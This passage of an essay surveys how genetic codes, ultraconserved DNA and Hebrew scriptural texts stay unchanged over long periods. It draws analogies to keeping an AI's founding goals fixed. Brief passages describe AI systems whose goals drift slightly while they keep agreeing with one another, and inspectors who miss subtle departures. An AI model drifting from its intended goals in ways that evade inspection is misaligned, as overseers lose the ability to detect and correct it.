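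The genetic code has changed less than almost any gene. It is the table that matches three-letter groups, called codons, with amino acids. There are 64 codons for 20 amino acids and a stop signal, and nearly every organism uses the same table. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that once organisms had many proteins, almost any change to the table would have been fatal. A mutation in one gene alters one protein, but a change in the code alters every protein that uses the reassigned codon.

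Exceptions to the standard genetic code support this explanation. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply cells with energy, have a little DNA of their own. Human mitochondria read the codon UGA, normally a stop signal, as tryptophan. Their DNA encodes only 13 proteins, so a change to the code does less damage there. Some species of *Candida* yeast read CUG as serine instead of the standard leucine. The code can therefore change, but changes are rare and lineages seldom survive them.

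Organisms with the same codon table may use different enzymes to implement it. These enzymes attach each amino acid to the molecule that recognises its codons. Hartman and Smith describe two classes of them with different structures, and the enzyme for lysine belongs to one class in some organisms and to the other in the rest. At some point evolution replaced one with the other without changing lysine's codons.

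Genes have also stayed readable, unlike clay tablets whose scripts were forgotten. When a cell divides, each daughter cell receives working ribosomes as well as DNA, so cells have passed down genes together with the machinery that reads them for more than three billion years. This is the closest natural counterpart to the proposal by Finnveden and colleagues to store a mind that can interpret its own values.

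### Why mutation rates do not fall to zero

Even if most mutations that matter are harmful, evolution has not eliminated mutation. Biologists have explained how accurate gene copying has to be and why it has not become more accurate.

Manfred Eigen, a German chemist, addressed the minimum in 1971. Suppose a sequence has L letters and copying gets each one wrong with probability *u*. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^L, or about e^(−*u*L). If the original leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do, it holds its place in the population only if σe^(−*u*L) is greater than 1, which means

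L < ln σ / *u*

Beyond this error threshold, the original disappears among its mutants, however much better it is than they are.

If σ is 10, selection can preserve only about 230 letters at an error rate of one in 100, fewer than the 306 that specify H4. At one error in 100,000 the limit is 230,000 letters, and at *E. coli*'s error rate it is about 10 billion, over 2,000 times the size of its genome. This raises a puzzle about the origin of life, because the enzymes that make copying accurate need longer genes than inaccurate copying could have preserved.

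Herr and colleagues looked for such a limit in yeast by combining defects in proofreading and mismatch repair. Populations survived about 1,000 times the normal mutation rate, but they collapsed when mutations disabled more than about one in 1,000 copies of any given gene per cell division.

A rough calculation shows why the limit falls about there. Yeast can't grow without about 1,000 of its genes, and these cells had one copy of each. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking, new cells lose one essential gene on average, and about 37% lose none. Each parent then leaves an average of 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 healthy daughters, so the population shrinks. In Eigen's model, mutants survive after the best sequence is lost, but here the mutants die too.

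Herr and colleagues isolated 113 independent survivors, 39 of which had a further mutation in the defective polymerase itself. The team found that every one of these mutations reduced the error rate, and the strongest brought it back to normal. The other 74 survivors apparently had helpful changes elsewhere in the genome. Selection can therefore restore accurate copying, but in this case it did so only after nearly all the cells had died.

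Michael Lynch, an American evolutionary biologist, proposed the drift-barrier hypothesis to explain why DNA copying stops becoming more accurate. An organism that copies its DNA more accurately leaves descendants with fewer harmful mutations, so selection favours accuracy. But each improvement leaves less harm for the next one to prevent. Eventually the benefit is so small that chance outweighs it, and mutations that make copying slightly worse spread as easily as those that make it slightly better. Large populations should reach greater accuracy before this happens, because chance matters less in them.

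Humans have a higher mutation rate per generation than fruit flies, nematode worms, yeast or thale cress, all of which have had much larger populations over their evolution. The human rate is about 60 times that of *E. coli*, although a human generation involves many more rounds of DNA copying.

Other biologists think that selection keeps the mutation rate above its lowest possible level. Accurate copying takes time and energy, and a population in a changing environment may benefit from some mutation. Liu and Zhang argued in 2021 that selection maintains the rate in yeast, partly because random mutations often lowered it, which would be unexpected if evolution had already pushed it as low as it could. Ten of their 13 strains turned out to carry a mismatch-repair gene without its stop signal, which added 24 amino acids to the protein. Liu and Zhang (2023) report in *Author Correction* that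 they repeated the affected experiments with the correct gene.

The question matters little for digital storage. Evolution made DNA copying only good enough, because an improvement had to benefit organisms enough to affect their survival. Engineers don't have that limit and can add copies for as long as they see a risk.

### Human genes in yeast

H4 is an extreme case because both the protein and its job stayed nearly the same. In 2015, biologists at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether ancient genes can still do the same job after their sequences have changed a great deal. Yeast and humans, which last shared an ancestor about a billion years ago, have several thousand genes in common, but the corresponding proteins match at only 32% of their amino acids on average.

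Researchers chose genes that yeast can't live without and that have a single human counterpart. They removed or switched off each yeast gene, which normally stops growth, and gave the cell the human version. The human version kept the yeast growing for 176 of the 414 genes they could assess, and for 47% of genes when they included results from earlier studies.

Sequence similarity was a poor predictor of whether a human gene would work in yeast. Human genes usually worked if their proteins matched the yeast's at more than half the positions and usually failed below a fifth, but most pairs lay between these extremes. UT News' *Partly human yeast show a common ancestor's lasting legacy* (2015) reports that the best predictor was which other genes a gene worked with. Genes that act together in one process tended to be either all replaceable or all irreplaceable. For example, 17 of 19 human genes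 for making sterols, the family of molecules that includes cholesterol, worked in yeast, but none of the genes for starting DNA replication did.

The proteasome, a barrel-shaped machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, shows how this can happen. Human proteins could replace every part the team tested in one kind of ring in the barrel, but most replacements in the other kind failed. Changing a single amino acid made one of the failed human proteins work. The parts of a ring fit together, so a change in one can allow a change in its neighbour. Over a billion years, each species' ring can change a lot while its parts still fit each other.

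This is strong evidence, with limits, that a gene's function can outlast its exact sequence. The team picked essential genes with a clear human counterpart, which are among the best preserved. They tested the yeast in a laboratory with one gene replaced at a time, and a protein that works there might still fail in the wild. Some human genes were toxic to yeast until the team reduced their activity.

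The failures are also relevant to any system that checks its parts against one another. AI systems that adjust to each other can change together, like the parts of the ring, and agree with one another the whole time. Comparing them with a stored original, as in MacAskill's scheme, would reveal the change, just as putting a human part into a yeast proteasome does.

### Whether selection could protect a goal

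Unlike error-correcting codes, which act only on stored digits, selection acts on behaviour. If a mutation in the H4 gene escapes proofreading and mismatch repair, later rounds of copying will preserve it, but the cell will pack its DNA badly and its descendants will probably die out. A running AI would need this kind of check, since its goal could change even if every stored digit were correct.

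Natural selection favours reproduction in present conditions, and preserves resemblance to an ancestor only as a by-product. Most mammals make their own vitamin C. An ancestor of monkeys, apes and humans lost this ability tens of millions of years ago, probably because its food supplied enough. Humans still carry the broken remains of the gene, whose sequence had lasted for a very long time before it stopped mattering. Selection also spreads changes that make a gene work better.

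AI systems that competed for computers or for users would face the same kind of selection. The goals that spread would be the ones that helped a system get copied, whatever its founders had wanted. To preserve a particular goal through selection, founders would have to make survival depend on keeping it, for instance by having inspectors replace any system that departed from it with a fresh copy.

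That would work only if the inspectors could recognise departures. A cell with a badly damaged H4 soon fails in any environment, but an AI whose goal had shifted slightly might behave exactly as before for centuries, until it met a situation where the old and new goals called for different choices. If one small shift occurred each year and inspectors caught 999 in every 1,000, about 1,000 would get through in a million years. The two changes in H4 got through because they made little difference to the organism, but inspectors could miss important shifts that were hard to see.

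Selection also needs healthy alternatives. Yeast recovered from high mutation rates because a few of a great many cells happened to carry the right change. If an institution's AIs all came from the same weights, there might be no such exceptions among them. In that case, shutting down the worst of them would not bring back the founders' goal without an unaltered original.

The ancient genes that survive are mostly ones no organism could live without, whereas an institution could abandon its founders' goal and still keep its computers, power and staff.

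## Ultraconserved DNA

Selection usually preserves what a gene does while letting its exact letters change, but some stretches of the human genome have stayed the same letter for letter. In 2004 Gill Bejerano and colleagues compared the human, mouse and rat genomes and listed 481 stretches of at least 200 letters that are identical in all three. The three species last shared an ancestor about 80 million years ago. When researchers first found long matches with human DNA in the mouse genome, they suspected that human DNA had contaminated the samples, according to *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* (Elnitski and Ovcharenko, 2018).

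Biologists call these stretches ultraconserved elements. Nearly 70% of them do not code for protein, so they can't have been conserved to keep a protein working, as histone H4 was.

### How unlikely they are

The mammalian rate used earlier for peas and cows, 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ changes per letter per year, gives a rough idea of how surprising the matches are. The human and mouse lineages have had 80 million years each to change, or 160 million in total, which means about 0.35 changes per letter. About 71.9% of neutral letters would still match, so the chance that 200 in a row match is

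0.719²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁹

The human genome has about 2.9 billion places where such a stretch could begin. Multiplying that by the probability of a match at each place gives an expected number of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰, and requiring the rat genome to match as well lowers it further.

This result depends heavily on the mutation rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, about 96.6% of letters would match, and the chance of 200 matches in a row would rise to about one in a thousand. If 1% of the genome mutated that slowly, hundreds of identical stretches would appear without any selection. Even then, the chance of a stretch as long as the longest non-coding one, at 731 letters, would be well under one in a thousand.

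### Selection or slow mutation

These stretches of DNA might be the same in different species because purifying selection removes almost every change, or because they are cold spots, where mutations are rare or cells repair them unusually well. The two explanations predict different patterns of variation among living people. In a cold spot, new variants would seldom arise, whereas under selection they would arise as often as elsewhere but few would become common.

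Sequences from thousands of people are consistent with selection preserving ultraconserved DNA. Snetkova, Ypsilanti and colleagues (2021) note in *Ultraconserved enhancer function does not require perfect sequence conservation* that common variants are scarce in these stretches while rare ones are about as frequent as in the rest of the genome, so a low mutation rate can't be the only reason the stretches are conserved.

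In *Allele Frequencies of Variants in Ultra Conserved Elements Identify Selective Pressure* (2014), Silla, Kepp and colleagues sequenced 2,884 highly conserved stretches of DNA in 280 Singaporean Chinese and 501 Italians, and added public data on 1,092 other people. Common variants tended to sit at letters that also vary more between species, even though the neighboring letters were strongly conserved. They were also less likely to fall where proteins that control genes attach to the DNA. Selection therefore seems to act on individual letters, with varying strength, rather than on each stretch as a whole.

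Researchers have disagreed about how strong this selection is. Some have estimated that it is at least as strong as selection on protein-coding DNA. One study, based on only 24 variants, concluded that it was weaker than selection on essential genes.

### Deleting the stretches

If selection preserves these stretches, losing one should do some harm. Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice* (2007) on four stretches of 222 to 731 letters, which they picked to make any harm easy to see. All four are enhancers, which raise the activity of a gene in particular tissues, often from some distance away. Each lies near a gene whose loss or disruption causes severe defects. The 731-letter stretch, for example, is next to *Arx*, which controls brain development, and male mice without *Arx* die shortly after birth.

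The team deleted each stretch and bred a line of mice without it. All four lines survived and had litters of normal size. The mice grew normally, all 16 followed in each line survived for 25 weeks, and 16 blood tests found only small differences. The team also looked for the defects that damage to the neighbouring genes would cause, such as small brains or abnormal kidneys. In one line, two of 102 mice had a single kidney, while none of their 30 normal littermates did. This is weak evidence of harm, because if 2% of all mice had one kidney, a group of 30 would contain none more than half the time.

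Diane Dickel, a genomicist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Scientific American in *“Dark Matter” DNA Influences Brain Development* that "those mice should have been dead." Ahituv and colleagues suggested that the harm might appear only outside the laboratory or over many generations, or that other enhancers had compensated for the missing ones.

Dickel, Ypsilanti and colleagues (2018) followed up both ideas in *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development*. They deleted four enhancers near *Arx*, singly and in pairs, in case one could stand in for another. Again the mice lived and bred. This time the team examined their brains closely, guided by where each enhancer was known to be active (Berkeley Lab's *The Paradox of Ultraconserved Enhancers* (2021) describes the approach). Nearly all the lines had abnormalities in the brain or in growth. Some mice weighed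 up to 15% less than normal. Losing one pair of enhancers left mice with 62% fewer of one type of nerve cell, and losing another pair left part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, small and disorganised. Dickel and colleagues concluded that the stretches probably survive because losing them causes deficits that look subtle in a laboratory.

Backup enhancers help explain why the mice lived, but they make the conservation harder to explain. If other enhancers can largely make up for losing a whole stretch of DNA, changing a single letter of it should hardly matter.

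### How little harm is enough

Selection can preserve a sequence even when the harm from changing it is far too small to detect in practice. Without selection, a 200-letter stretch would have changed about 70 times since the human and mouse lineages split. To reduce that to one change, selection must cut the rate about 70-fold, which requires an S of about 6 by the formula S/(e^S − 1) from the discussion of harmful mutations. In a population of 10,000, S is 6 if a change reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 0.015%, and in a larger population an even smaller reduction is enough. To detect a 0.015% difference reliably, a laboratory would have to count more than 300 million pups in each of two groups.

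Luck may partly explain why these stretches are unchanged. If selection allowed an average of one change per stretch, about 37% of the stretches would have none, so 1,300 such stretches would yield about 480 unchanged ones. Listing only those would introduce survivorship bias. The 2004 list does seem to be the extreme end of a range of conservation. *Algorithms for locating extremely conserved elements in multiple sequence alignments* reports that similar lists from other sets of species overlap surprisingly little with it, and that many stretches that miss the cut-off are under similar constraint.

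Weak selection combined with luck could therefore produce hundreds of identical stretches, but only if changing almost any letter does a little harm. In ordinary enhancers, though, proteins attach to short sequences within the enhancer, and changing one letter tends to have little or no effect.

### Changing the letters

Ultraconserved enhancers may be unusually sensitive to changes in their sequence. To test this, Snetkova and colleagues made 74 altered versions of 23 of them, changing 2%, 5% or 20% of the ultraconserved letters. They mainly changed letters that about 100 vertebrates share and places where proteins were likely to attach. They then joined each version to a gene that produces a visible stain, put it into mouse embryos and had five people score the staining without knowing which version they were looking at.

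Of the 23 enhancers, 19 produced the normal pattern in at least one altered version, and the other four lost activity in every one. Ten of the 19 produced the normal pattern even with 5% of their letters changed, which would be 20 letters in a 400-letter stretch.

A change could also do harm by switching a gene on in the wrong tissue. But only four of the 74 versions gained any activity, and in two of those the stain just appeared more reliably in the usual tissues. The team also checked nine enhancers three days later in development, and five of the altered versions still showed no loss of activity.

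The staining tests take an enhancer out of its usual place in the genome, so the team also put altered versions into the mouse genome itself. They made two versions of one enhancer near *Arx*, each with 5% of its letters changed. Mice with the version that had worked normally in the staining test had the usual number of a certain type of nerve cell, while mice with the version that had failed the test had 21% more. Deleting the whole enhancer also raises the number of these cells.

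The two versions had the same number of changes, so it matters a great deal which letters change. Some letters are clearly needed, but many seem unnecessary for anything the tests could measure. The tests could not detect a disadvantage of 0.015%, and the team tried only a few of the possible changes. Snetkova and colleagues think the stretches probably have other functions too, which would help explain why selection preserves so many of their letters.

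### When the stretches arose and where they lie

In *The Evolution of Ultraconserved Elements in Vertebrates*, Cummins, Watson and colleagues (2024) traced the history of these stretches using a looser definition. They compared 20 placental mammals and found 12,813 stretches of at least 100 letters with at least 97% identity in at least half the species. Only 279 met that standard in all 20.

They then searched for the same stretches in about 200 other animals. Only about 10% have a recognisable counterpart in species whose lineages split from ours before jaws evolved. More than half appeared during the evolution of jawed fishes, before sharks and bony fishes separated about 460 million years ago. The 279 strictest stretches are still about 94.5% identical between humans and the coelacanth, a fish whose lineage split from ours about 415 million years ago. An earlier study cited by Cummins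 and colleagues estimated that in mammals such stretches change by about 0.01 substitutions per letter every 100 million years, a tenth of the rate in protein-coding DNA.

The ultraconserved stretches changed quickly in early vertebrates, then almost stopped changing in the ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals. Whatever keeps them from changing seems to have grown stronger after they arose.

Fedorova, Orlov and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Random Association of Ultraconserved Genomic Elements (UCE) with Human Genes*, mapped the same 12,813 stretches in the human genome. About 40% lie within 20,000 letters of another, although the average spacing is about 230,000. Genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, contain 2,595 of them, about seven times as many as expected by chance. One family of 344 transcription factor genes, which mostly help to silence repetitive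 DNA, is an exception. It contains only one of the stretches, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

The pattern suggests that the stretches help control genes that shape the early embryo. These genes affect many others, so a small error in controlling them could have wide effects and therefore face stronger selection. The map can't show why selection would preserve one particular letter, and Fedorova and colleagues consider the reason for the conservation unresolved.

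### Explanations for the exactness

Cummins and colleagues suggest that each stretch, or the RNA that cells copy from it, may interact with many partners. A change that worked with one partner would then disrupt interactions with others, so they would all have to change together. The genetic code has stayed nearly fixed for a similar reason.

Fedorova and colleagues favour a physical explanation, in which the unusual mix of letters gives the DNA a special shape that matters for controlling genes. But no one has yet identified a shape that would require this degree of conservation, or a protein that depends on such a shape.

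*Abnormal Dosage of Ultraconserved Elements Is Highly Disfavored in Healthy Cells* discusses a proposal that comes closer to error checking. An animal has two copies of most of its DNA, one from each parent. If the two copies of an ultraconserved stretch paired up, and a mismatch between them harmed the cell, selection would act against any new mutation, because a mutation always begins in a single copy. The sequence would persist, whatever its function, because it was already the common version, as with the journals in LOCKSS. However, researchers have found about thirty thousand variants in such stretches in people, few of which have any known effect, so any harm from a mismatch must usually be small.

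### What a founder could learn from it

Ultraconserved DNA is the closest natural example of a record preserved exactly through 80 million years of constant recopying. It shows that such preservation is possible, but biologists can't fully explain what keeps the sequences unchanged, so it gives an AI's founders no method to copy.

These stretches also weren't chosen in advance. Biologists identified them afterwards by looking for what had not changed, while founders would have to decide beforehand which file to preserve. At two bits per letter, 481 stretches of 200 letters hold about 24 kilobytes, out of roughly 725 megabytes in the genome. A file of weights could be millions of times larger than 24 kilobytes.

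If ultraconserved stretches of DNA stay unchanged because mutations in them put carriers at a slight disadvantage, the process needs thousands of competing individuals and a great many generations. An institution with a few dozen copies of an AI could not rely on it.

Humans and mice share identical ultraconserved sequences but don't always use them in the same way. Cummins and colleagues measured how much RNA cells copy from these sequences in seven organs at different ages. In the human brain, heart and kidney, cells generally copied more during development, whereas in most mouse organs they copied more in adulthood.

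## The Hebrew Bible

Jewish scribes have copied the Hebrew Bible by hand for more than two thousand years, and for most of that time they have tried not to change a single letter. They checked new copies against a version they regarded as correct, whereas natural selection kept some stretches of DNA identical without anyone deciding which version to keep. The scribes' text is a canon, meaning that the community treats its wording as fixed.

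Modern Hebrew Bibles follow the Masoretic Text, named after the Masoretes, scholars who annotated it between about the seventh and tenth centuries CE, chiefly at Tiberias by the Sea of Galilee. The oldest complete copy is the Leningrad Codex, a bound book from about 1008 CE.

Hebrew script mainly records consonants. The letters *dbr* can spell "word", "plague" or "he spoke", and readers once learned by ear which was meant. The Masoretes added marks for the vowels and the chanting. Emanuel Tov, a biblical scholar, notes that these marks are medieval, whereas the consonants are virtually the same in some much older scrolls. In Genesis 47:31, Jacob bows at the head of his bed according to the Masoretic vowels, but Jews who translated the book into Greek about a thousand years earlier read the letters for "bed" as "staff".

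### Rules for copying

The Talmud, the main collection of ancient rabbinic law and debate, requires a scribe to copy from a written text even if he knows the passage by heart, and forbids anyone to keep an uncorrected scroll for more than thirty days. According to one passage, the Temple treasury in Jerusalem paid people to correct scrolls, which must have been before the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE.

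The rules are strictest for the Torah, the first five books, which congregations read aloud from a handwritten scroll. A rabbi on the question-and-answer site Yeshiva.co explains that a congregation may not read even one word from a scroll with a mistake until a certified scribe has corrected it. Most congregations read the whole Torah every year, and listeners correct the reader when they hear a wrong word, so regular reading can also reveal errors in the scroll.

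Most of the remaining differences between scrolls don't change the sound, so listeners can't hear them. Many Hebrew words can be spelled with or without an extra letter that hints at a vowel. A reader's question on Yeshiva.co cites the usual count of nine spelling differences between communities, or about one in every 34,000 of the Torah's 304,805 letters. These differences mainly separate Yemenite scrolls from the rest. Only the one in Genesis 9:29 changes the sound, because the verb in "all the days of Noah were" is singular in some scrolls and plural in others.

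One of the silent differences is in a word about crushed testicles in Deuteronomy 23:2. Most scrolls end it with the letter heh, while Yemenite scrolls and those of the Hasidic movement Chabad end it with a different letter. The Jewish Press' *Oldest Torah Scroll Proves Yemenite, Chabad Versions Right* (2016) reported that a European scroll from about 1270 supports the Yemenite spelling, though one scroll can't settle which spelling came first.

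Such close agreement is impressive given how far Yemen is from Europe. But it makes copying by hand look more accurate than it is, because scribes have had printed Bibles to check against for about five centuries.

### Model copies

A scribe correcting a scroll needs a better one to compare it with. *The Aleppo Codex*, a collection of translated Jewish texts, includes a passage from the Sifre, an early rabbinic commentary, about three scrolls in the Temple court that differed in a few words. According to the Sifre, the sages adopted the reading found in two of the three scrolls each time. The simplest error-correcting code uses the same majority vote. This method would have failed if scribes had copied two of the scrolls from the same faulty one.

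Later scribes often relied on a single authoritative book. Maimonides, a twelfth-century jurist, wrote that he had seen serious errors in the paragraph layout of every scroll he examined. He settled the correct layout by following a codex that Aaron ben Asher, a leading Masorete, had corrected. Most scholars think this was the Aleppo Codex, from about 930.

A single model copy is easy to lose. Most of the Aleppo Codex's Torah section disappeared after rioters in 1947 attacked the synagogue that held it. Earlier visitors had recorded how the codex compared with other copies, and *Looking Under the Hood of a Torah Scroll, Part 2*, from Nehemia's Wall, describes how scholars used those records to reconstruct the missing text almost letter by letter.

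The reconstruction can also be used to check the accuracy of earlier copying. Sanders (2023), in *Rediscovered Fragments Shed New Light on a Proto-Masoretic Torah Scroll*, examined pieces of a Torah scroll between one and three centuries older than the codex. He found no spelling differences between the surviving text and the reconstruction, although the scroll has small spelling differences from other respected early codices. Copying was therefore extremely accurate in at least one line of manuscripts.

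### Counting words and letters

The Masoretes surrounded the text with thousands of notes. Ofer's *The masora on scripture and its methods* describes them as a defence mechanism. Short notes in the side margins record how often a word or spelling occurs, and longer notes above and below the columns often list the places. Beside the first word of Genesis, *bereshit* ("in the beginning"), a note records that the word occurs five times in the Bible, three of them at the start of a verse. If a copyist added the word in a sixth place, a corrector who searched for all the occurrences would find one too many.

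Many notes concern rare spellings, which copyists tend to replace with common ones. Each note covers a group of positions scattered through the Bible, somewhat as each of Hamming's check digits does within a block. If a note lists the places, the corrector can also use it to find which one is wrong, whereas an ordinary checksum only reveals that something has changed.

But the notes leave much of the text unchecked, and a count of all the letters is a far weaker check on the rest than a checksum would be. It can't detect a swap of one letter for another, and additions and omissions can cancel out. If a copyist makes ten mistakes with vowel letters, each equally likely to add a letter or drop one, the total will still be right about a quarter of the time.

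Scribes also made mistakes when copying the notes. Some wrote them in tiny letters arranged in the shapes of animals or plants, and seem to have cared more about the picture than the content. Even in the Leningrad Codex, some notes contradict the text beside them, so a person has to decide which is wrong.

According to the Talmud, people called the early sages *soferim*, which can mean both "scribes" and "counters", because they counted every letter of the Torah. They said the middle letter was in Leviticus 11:42. In present-day scrolls, that letter is nearly 5,000 places past the middle. The sages may have had a different text or meant something else by "middle", or nobody may have made the count. When Rav Yosef, a Babylonian rabbi, asked which half the letter belonged to, his colleagues suggested bringing a scroll and counting again. He replied that the early sages had known exactly which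 words are spelled with extra vowel letters, but "we are not proficient".

### Isaiah, more than a thousand years earlier

In the late 1940s and 1950s, shepherds and archaeologists found the Dead Sea Scrolls in caves near Qumran, in the Judean Desert. One of them, the Great Isaiah Scroll, has all 66 chapters of Isaiah and is the only complete biblical book from the caves, according to the Interpreter Foundation's *The Great Isaiah Scroll (1QIsaA)*. The scroll is 1,100 to 1,200 years older than the Leningrad Codex.

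Descriptions of how closely the Great Isaiah Scroll matches the Masoretic Text vary widely. Goncalves (1992), in *The Isaiah Scroll*, calls the consonants "basically identical", with a few hundred textual variants. Eugene Ulrich, who co-edited the scroll's official edition, puts the number at more than 2,600 in Biblical Archaeology Review's *Insertions in the Great Isaiah Scroll*. Scriptural Mormonism's *Robert Rezetko on the Complications with the Common Evangelical Appeal* (2026) quotes Rezetko, who rejects the phrase "almost identical" but explains that the 2,600 are differences from all the other witnesses to Isaiah, including other scrolls and the Greek translation. The match can look poor when individual letters are compared. *Great Isaiah Scroll and the Masoretic Text* reports 19 differing letters in a 23-word passage of chapter 53.

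Most of the differences are in spelling or grammar and hardly affect the meaning. For example, the scroll often writes the common word *ki* ("because") with an extra silent letter. Goncalves reports that the scroll's language was deliberately updated, at a time when Jews also spoke Aramaic and Greek. Whoever updated it apparently thought a copy could be faithful without matching the original letter for letter, unlike the later scribes who rejected a scroll for one wrong letter.

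A few differences do change the meaning. Isaiah 3:24 lists luxuries that women will lose and what will replace them, such as a rope instead of a belt. In the Masoretic Text the last item reads "*ki* instead of beauty". If *ki* has its common meaning, "for", nothing obvious replaces the beauty, so readers took it to be a rare word for a burn or brand. In the Great Isaiah Scroll the line has one more word and reads "for instead of beauty, shame". In *Six Viable Readings from Isaiah 1–39 in the Great Isaiah Scroll (1QIsaa)*, Flint (2016) includes this verse among six where he thinks the scroll most likely has the original text. If he is right, later scribes carefully copied the line without its last word, and readers invented a meaning for *ki* to make sense of it.

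The Masoretic version of Isaiah 40:7–8 has "The grass withers, the flower fades" twice, with a sentence comparing people to grass in between. The scroll's original scribe wrote the phrase only once and left out the sentence. The Greek translation also lacks the sentence, so Ulrich concludes that someone added it to the text that became standard. But a copyist whose eye jumped from the first "The grass withers" to the second would also have skipped it, and two copyists could have made that mistake independently. The agreement between the scroll and the Greek is therefore weaker evidence for an addition than it seems.

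The Leningrad Codex doesn't descend from the Great Isaiah Scroll, so these differences can't all be treated as mistakes that scribes made between the two. A second, more fragmentary Isaiah scroll from Qumran is much closer to the Masoretic Text, as Rezetko notes, so at least two forms of the book existed at about the same time. To measure how accurately scribes copied the standard text, scholars need early copies of that text.

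### Dating the scrolls

*Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* (Popović, Dhali and colleagues, 2025) reports radiocarbon dates for 30 manuscripts, most of them from Qumran. The team first removed fats that could distort the results. They then trained a program called Enoch on 24 manuscripts to predict dates from letter shapes. Its predictions differed from the radiocarbon dates by about 30 years on average. The team's handwriting experts judged 79% of its predictions for 135 undated scrolls realistic. Enoch dated the Great Isaiah Scroll to 180–100 BCE, whereas Ulrich gives 125–100 BCE.

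Many of the new dates are earlier than the traditional ones, and scholars disagree about whether to trust them. Nongbri (2025), in *New Radiocarbon Analysis of the Dead Sea Scrolls*, found that nine of 26 results did not overlap with the dates that earlier editors had estimated from handwriting. He blames this partly on the editors, whose ranges were sometimes as short as 30 years, less than some scribes' working lives. In Bible History Daily's *Can AI Date the Dead Sea Scrolls?*, Christopher Rollston, a specialist in ancient Hebrew writing, objects to the range of 230–160 BCE for a copy of Daniel. That part of Daniel refers to events of 167 BCE, so only the last few years of the range are possible.

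The dispute matters for the history of Jewish scripts and beliefs. It hardly affects the comparison with the medieval text, because redating the Great Isaiah Scroll by 50 years changes an interval of eleven centuries by less than 5%.

### A burned scroll from En-Gedi

In 1970, archaeologists digging at En-Gedi, near the Dead Sea, found charred lumps of parchment in the Holy Ark of a synagogue that had burned down in about 600 CE. The lumps crumbled when touched. *From damage to discovery via virtual unwrapping* (Seales, Parker and colleagues, 2016) reports reading one of them without opening it.

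The team first scanned the scroll with X-rays to make a three-dimensional image with a resolution of 18 thousandths of a millimetre. The ink showed up as bright spots because it was denser than the parchment, perhaps because it contained a metal. Software then traced the surface of the parchment through the distorted layers, assigned each point the brightness found there, and flattened the result into a page. The team combined about 140 small pieces of surface by hand, covering five complete turns of the scroll.

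The deciphered text is the beginning of Leviticus. Of 35 lines, 18 had survived, and the researchers reconstructed the other 17. Seales and colleagues report that the deciphered text is "completely identical" to the consonants of the medieval Masoretic Text. Radiocarbon dating places the scroll in the third or fourth century CE, although a handwriting expert suggested the first or second. It therefore predates the Leningrad Codex by at least six centuries.

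The 18 surviving lines have 33 or 34 letters and spaces each, about 600 characters in total, or roughly 0.2% of the Torah. The reconstructed lines aren't evidence of a match, because scholars fill such gaps from the text they already know. Finding no differences in 600 letters is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 200, or about 1,500 differences across the Torah. The scroll is enough evidence to rule out variation on the scale of the Isaiah 53 passage, where about one letter in five differed, but not to show that the whole Torah was identical.

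Tov's *Understanding the Text of the Bible 65 Years after the Discovery* (2014) reports that 25 biblical scrolls from sites in the Judean Desert outside Qumran are also virtually identical to the medieval text. Scribes therefore seem to have kept its consonants almost unchanged for about 1,900 years, although Seales and colleagues, including Tov, see some variation in the scrolls from the first centuries CE.

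### Before there was one text

The more than 200 biblical scrolls from Qumran, most of them fragments, have much more varied texts. Tov thinks their users probably regarded all of them as authoritative. UASV Bible's *Textual Transmission of the Hebrew Text from 300 BCE to 135 CE* (2024) reports that three of the Jeremiah scrolls follow the Masoretic version, while another matches the shorter Hebrew text behind the Greek translation. The Greek Jeremiah is about an eighth shorter than the Masoretic version and puts some chapters in a different order. Ulrich counts at least four successive editions of Exodus, each expanding on the one before.

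Two other versions have survived in continuous use. The Septuagint, the Greek translation that Jews began in the third century BCE, became the Bible of the early Christians. The Samaritans, a community centred on Mount Gerizim, have their own Hebrew Torah, the Samaritan Pentateuch. It differs from the Masoretic Torah in about 6,000 places, mostly in spelling.

Scholars disagree about why there were so many versions. Frank Moore Cross proposed that separate "local texts" developed in Palestine, Egypt and Babylonia. Tov thinks the many texts don't fit into a few regional families.

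They also disagree about how one version prevailed by the end of the first century CE. According to *Socio-Religious Background and Stabilization*, most scholars believe that Jewish leaders deliberately standardised the text after the Romans destroyed the Temple. In the same paper, Tov argues that the Masoretic version prevailed largely by accident, because the people who remained in the Jewish community happened to use it. The Qumran scrolls lay hidden in caves, and the Samaritans and Christians who kept the other two versions were no longer part of that community.

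Some of the matching scrolls outside Qumran come from Masada, a fortress that the Romans captured in 73 or 74 CE. Scribes must therefore have been copying this text with great precision before any standardisation after 70 could have had much effect, which favours Tov's explanation that events removed the rivals of a group that had already chosen to copy exactly. In *‘Holy’ and ‘Unholy’ Texts of Hebrew Scripture* (2025), he credits the scribes behind the Masoretic version with a "no-change approach" that other scribes lacked.

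On either account, the version that became standard was not necessarily the best. In *The formation of the (proto‑)Masoretic text*, Tov supposes that the text of each book goes back to a single copy, and that these copies varied in quality. The Masoretic version of 1 Samuel 13:1 states that Saul was one year old when he became king. A number has evidently dropped out, and scribes have copied the sentence unchanged ever since. In hundreds of other places, the Masoretes left the written letters unchanged and noted in the margin a different word to read aloud.

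Some changes are so old that every known copy has them. Isaiah 48 ends with "There is no peace for the wicked, says the Lord", which Ulrich considers an insertion because it has no connection to the lines around it. The sentence is in every known manuscript, including the Great Isaiah Scroll, so scholars can only suspect from its style that it was added.

### The Greek New Testament

Nobody imposed a similar standard on the Greek New Testament for most of its history. Christians copied it in many places, and thousands of manuscripts of varying age and quality survive. According to Peter Gurry's *How Many Variants Are There in the Greek New Testament?* (Evangelical Textual Criticism, 2015), nobody knows how many variants they contain because scholars have not yet compared most of them in full.

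Gurry estimated the number of variants from parts of the New Testament whose manuscripts scholars had compared thoroughly. In the short letter of Jude he counted 1,694 variants, excluding spelling, or 3.54 per word. At that rate, the 138,020 words of the New Testament would have about 490,000. After considering three other sets of data, he settled on a round 500,000. He counted every place where manuscripts differ from one another, so the total includes the original readings, which he puts at 17–25% of the variants in most of his data.

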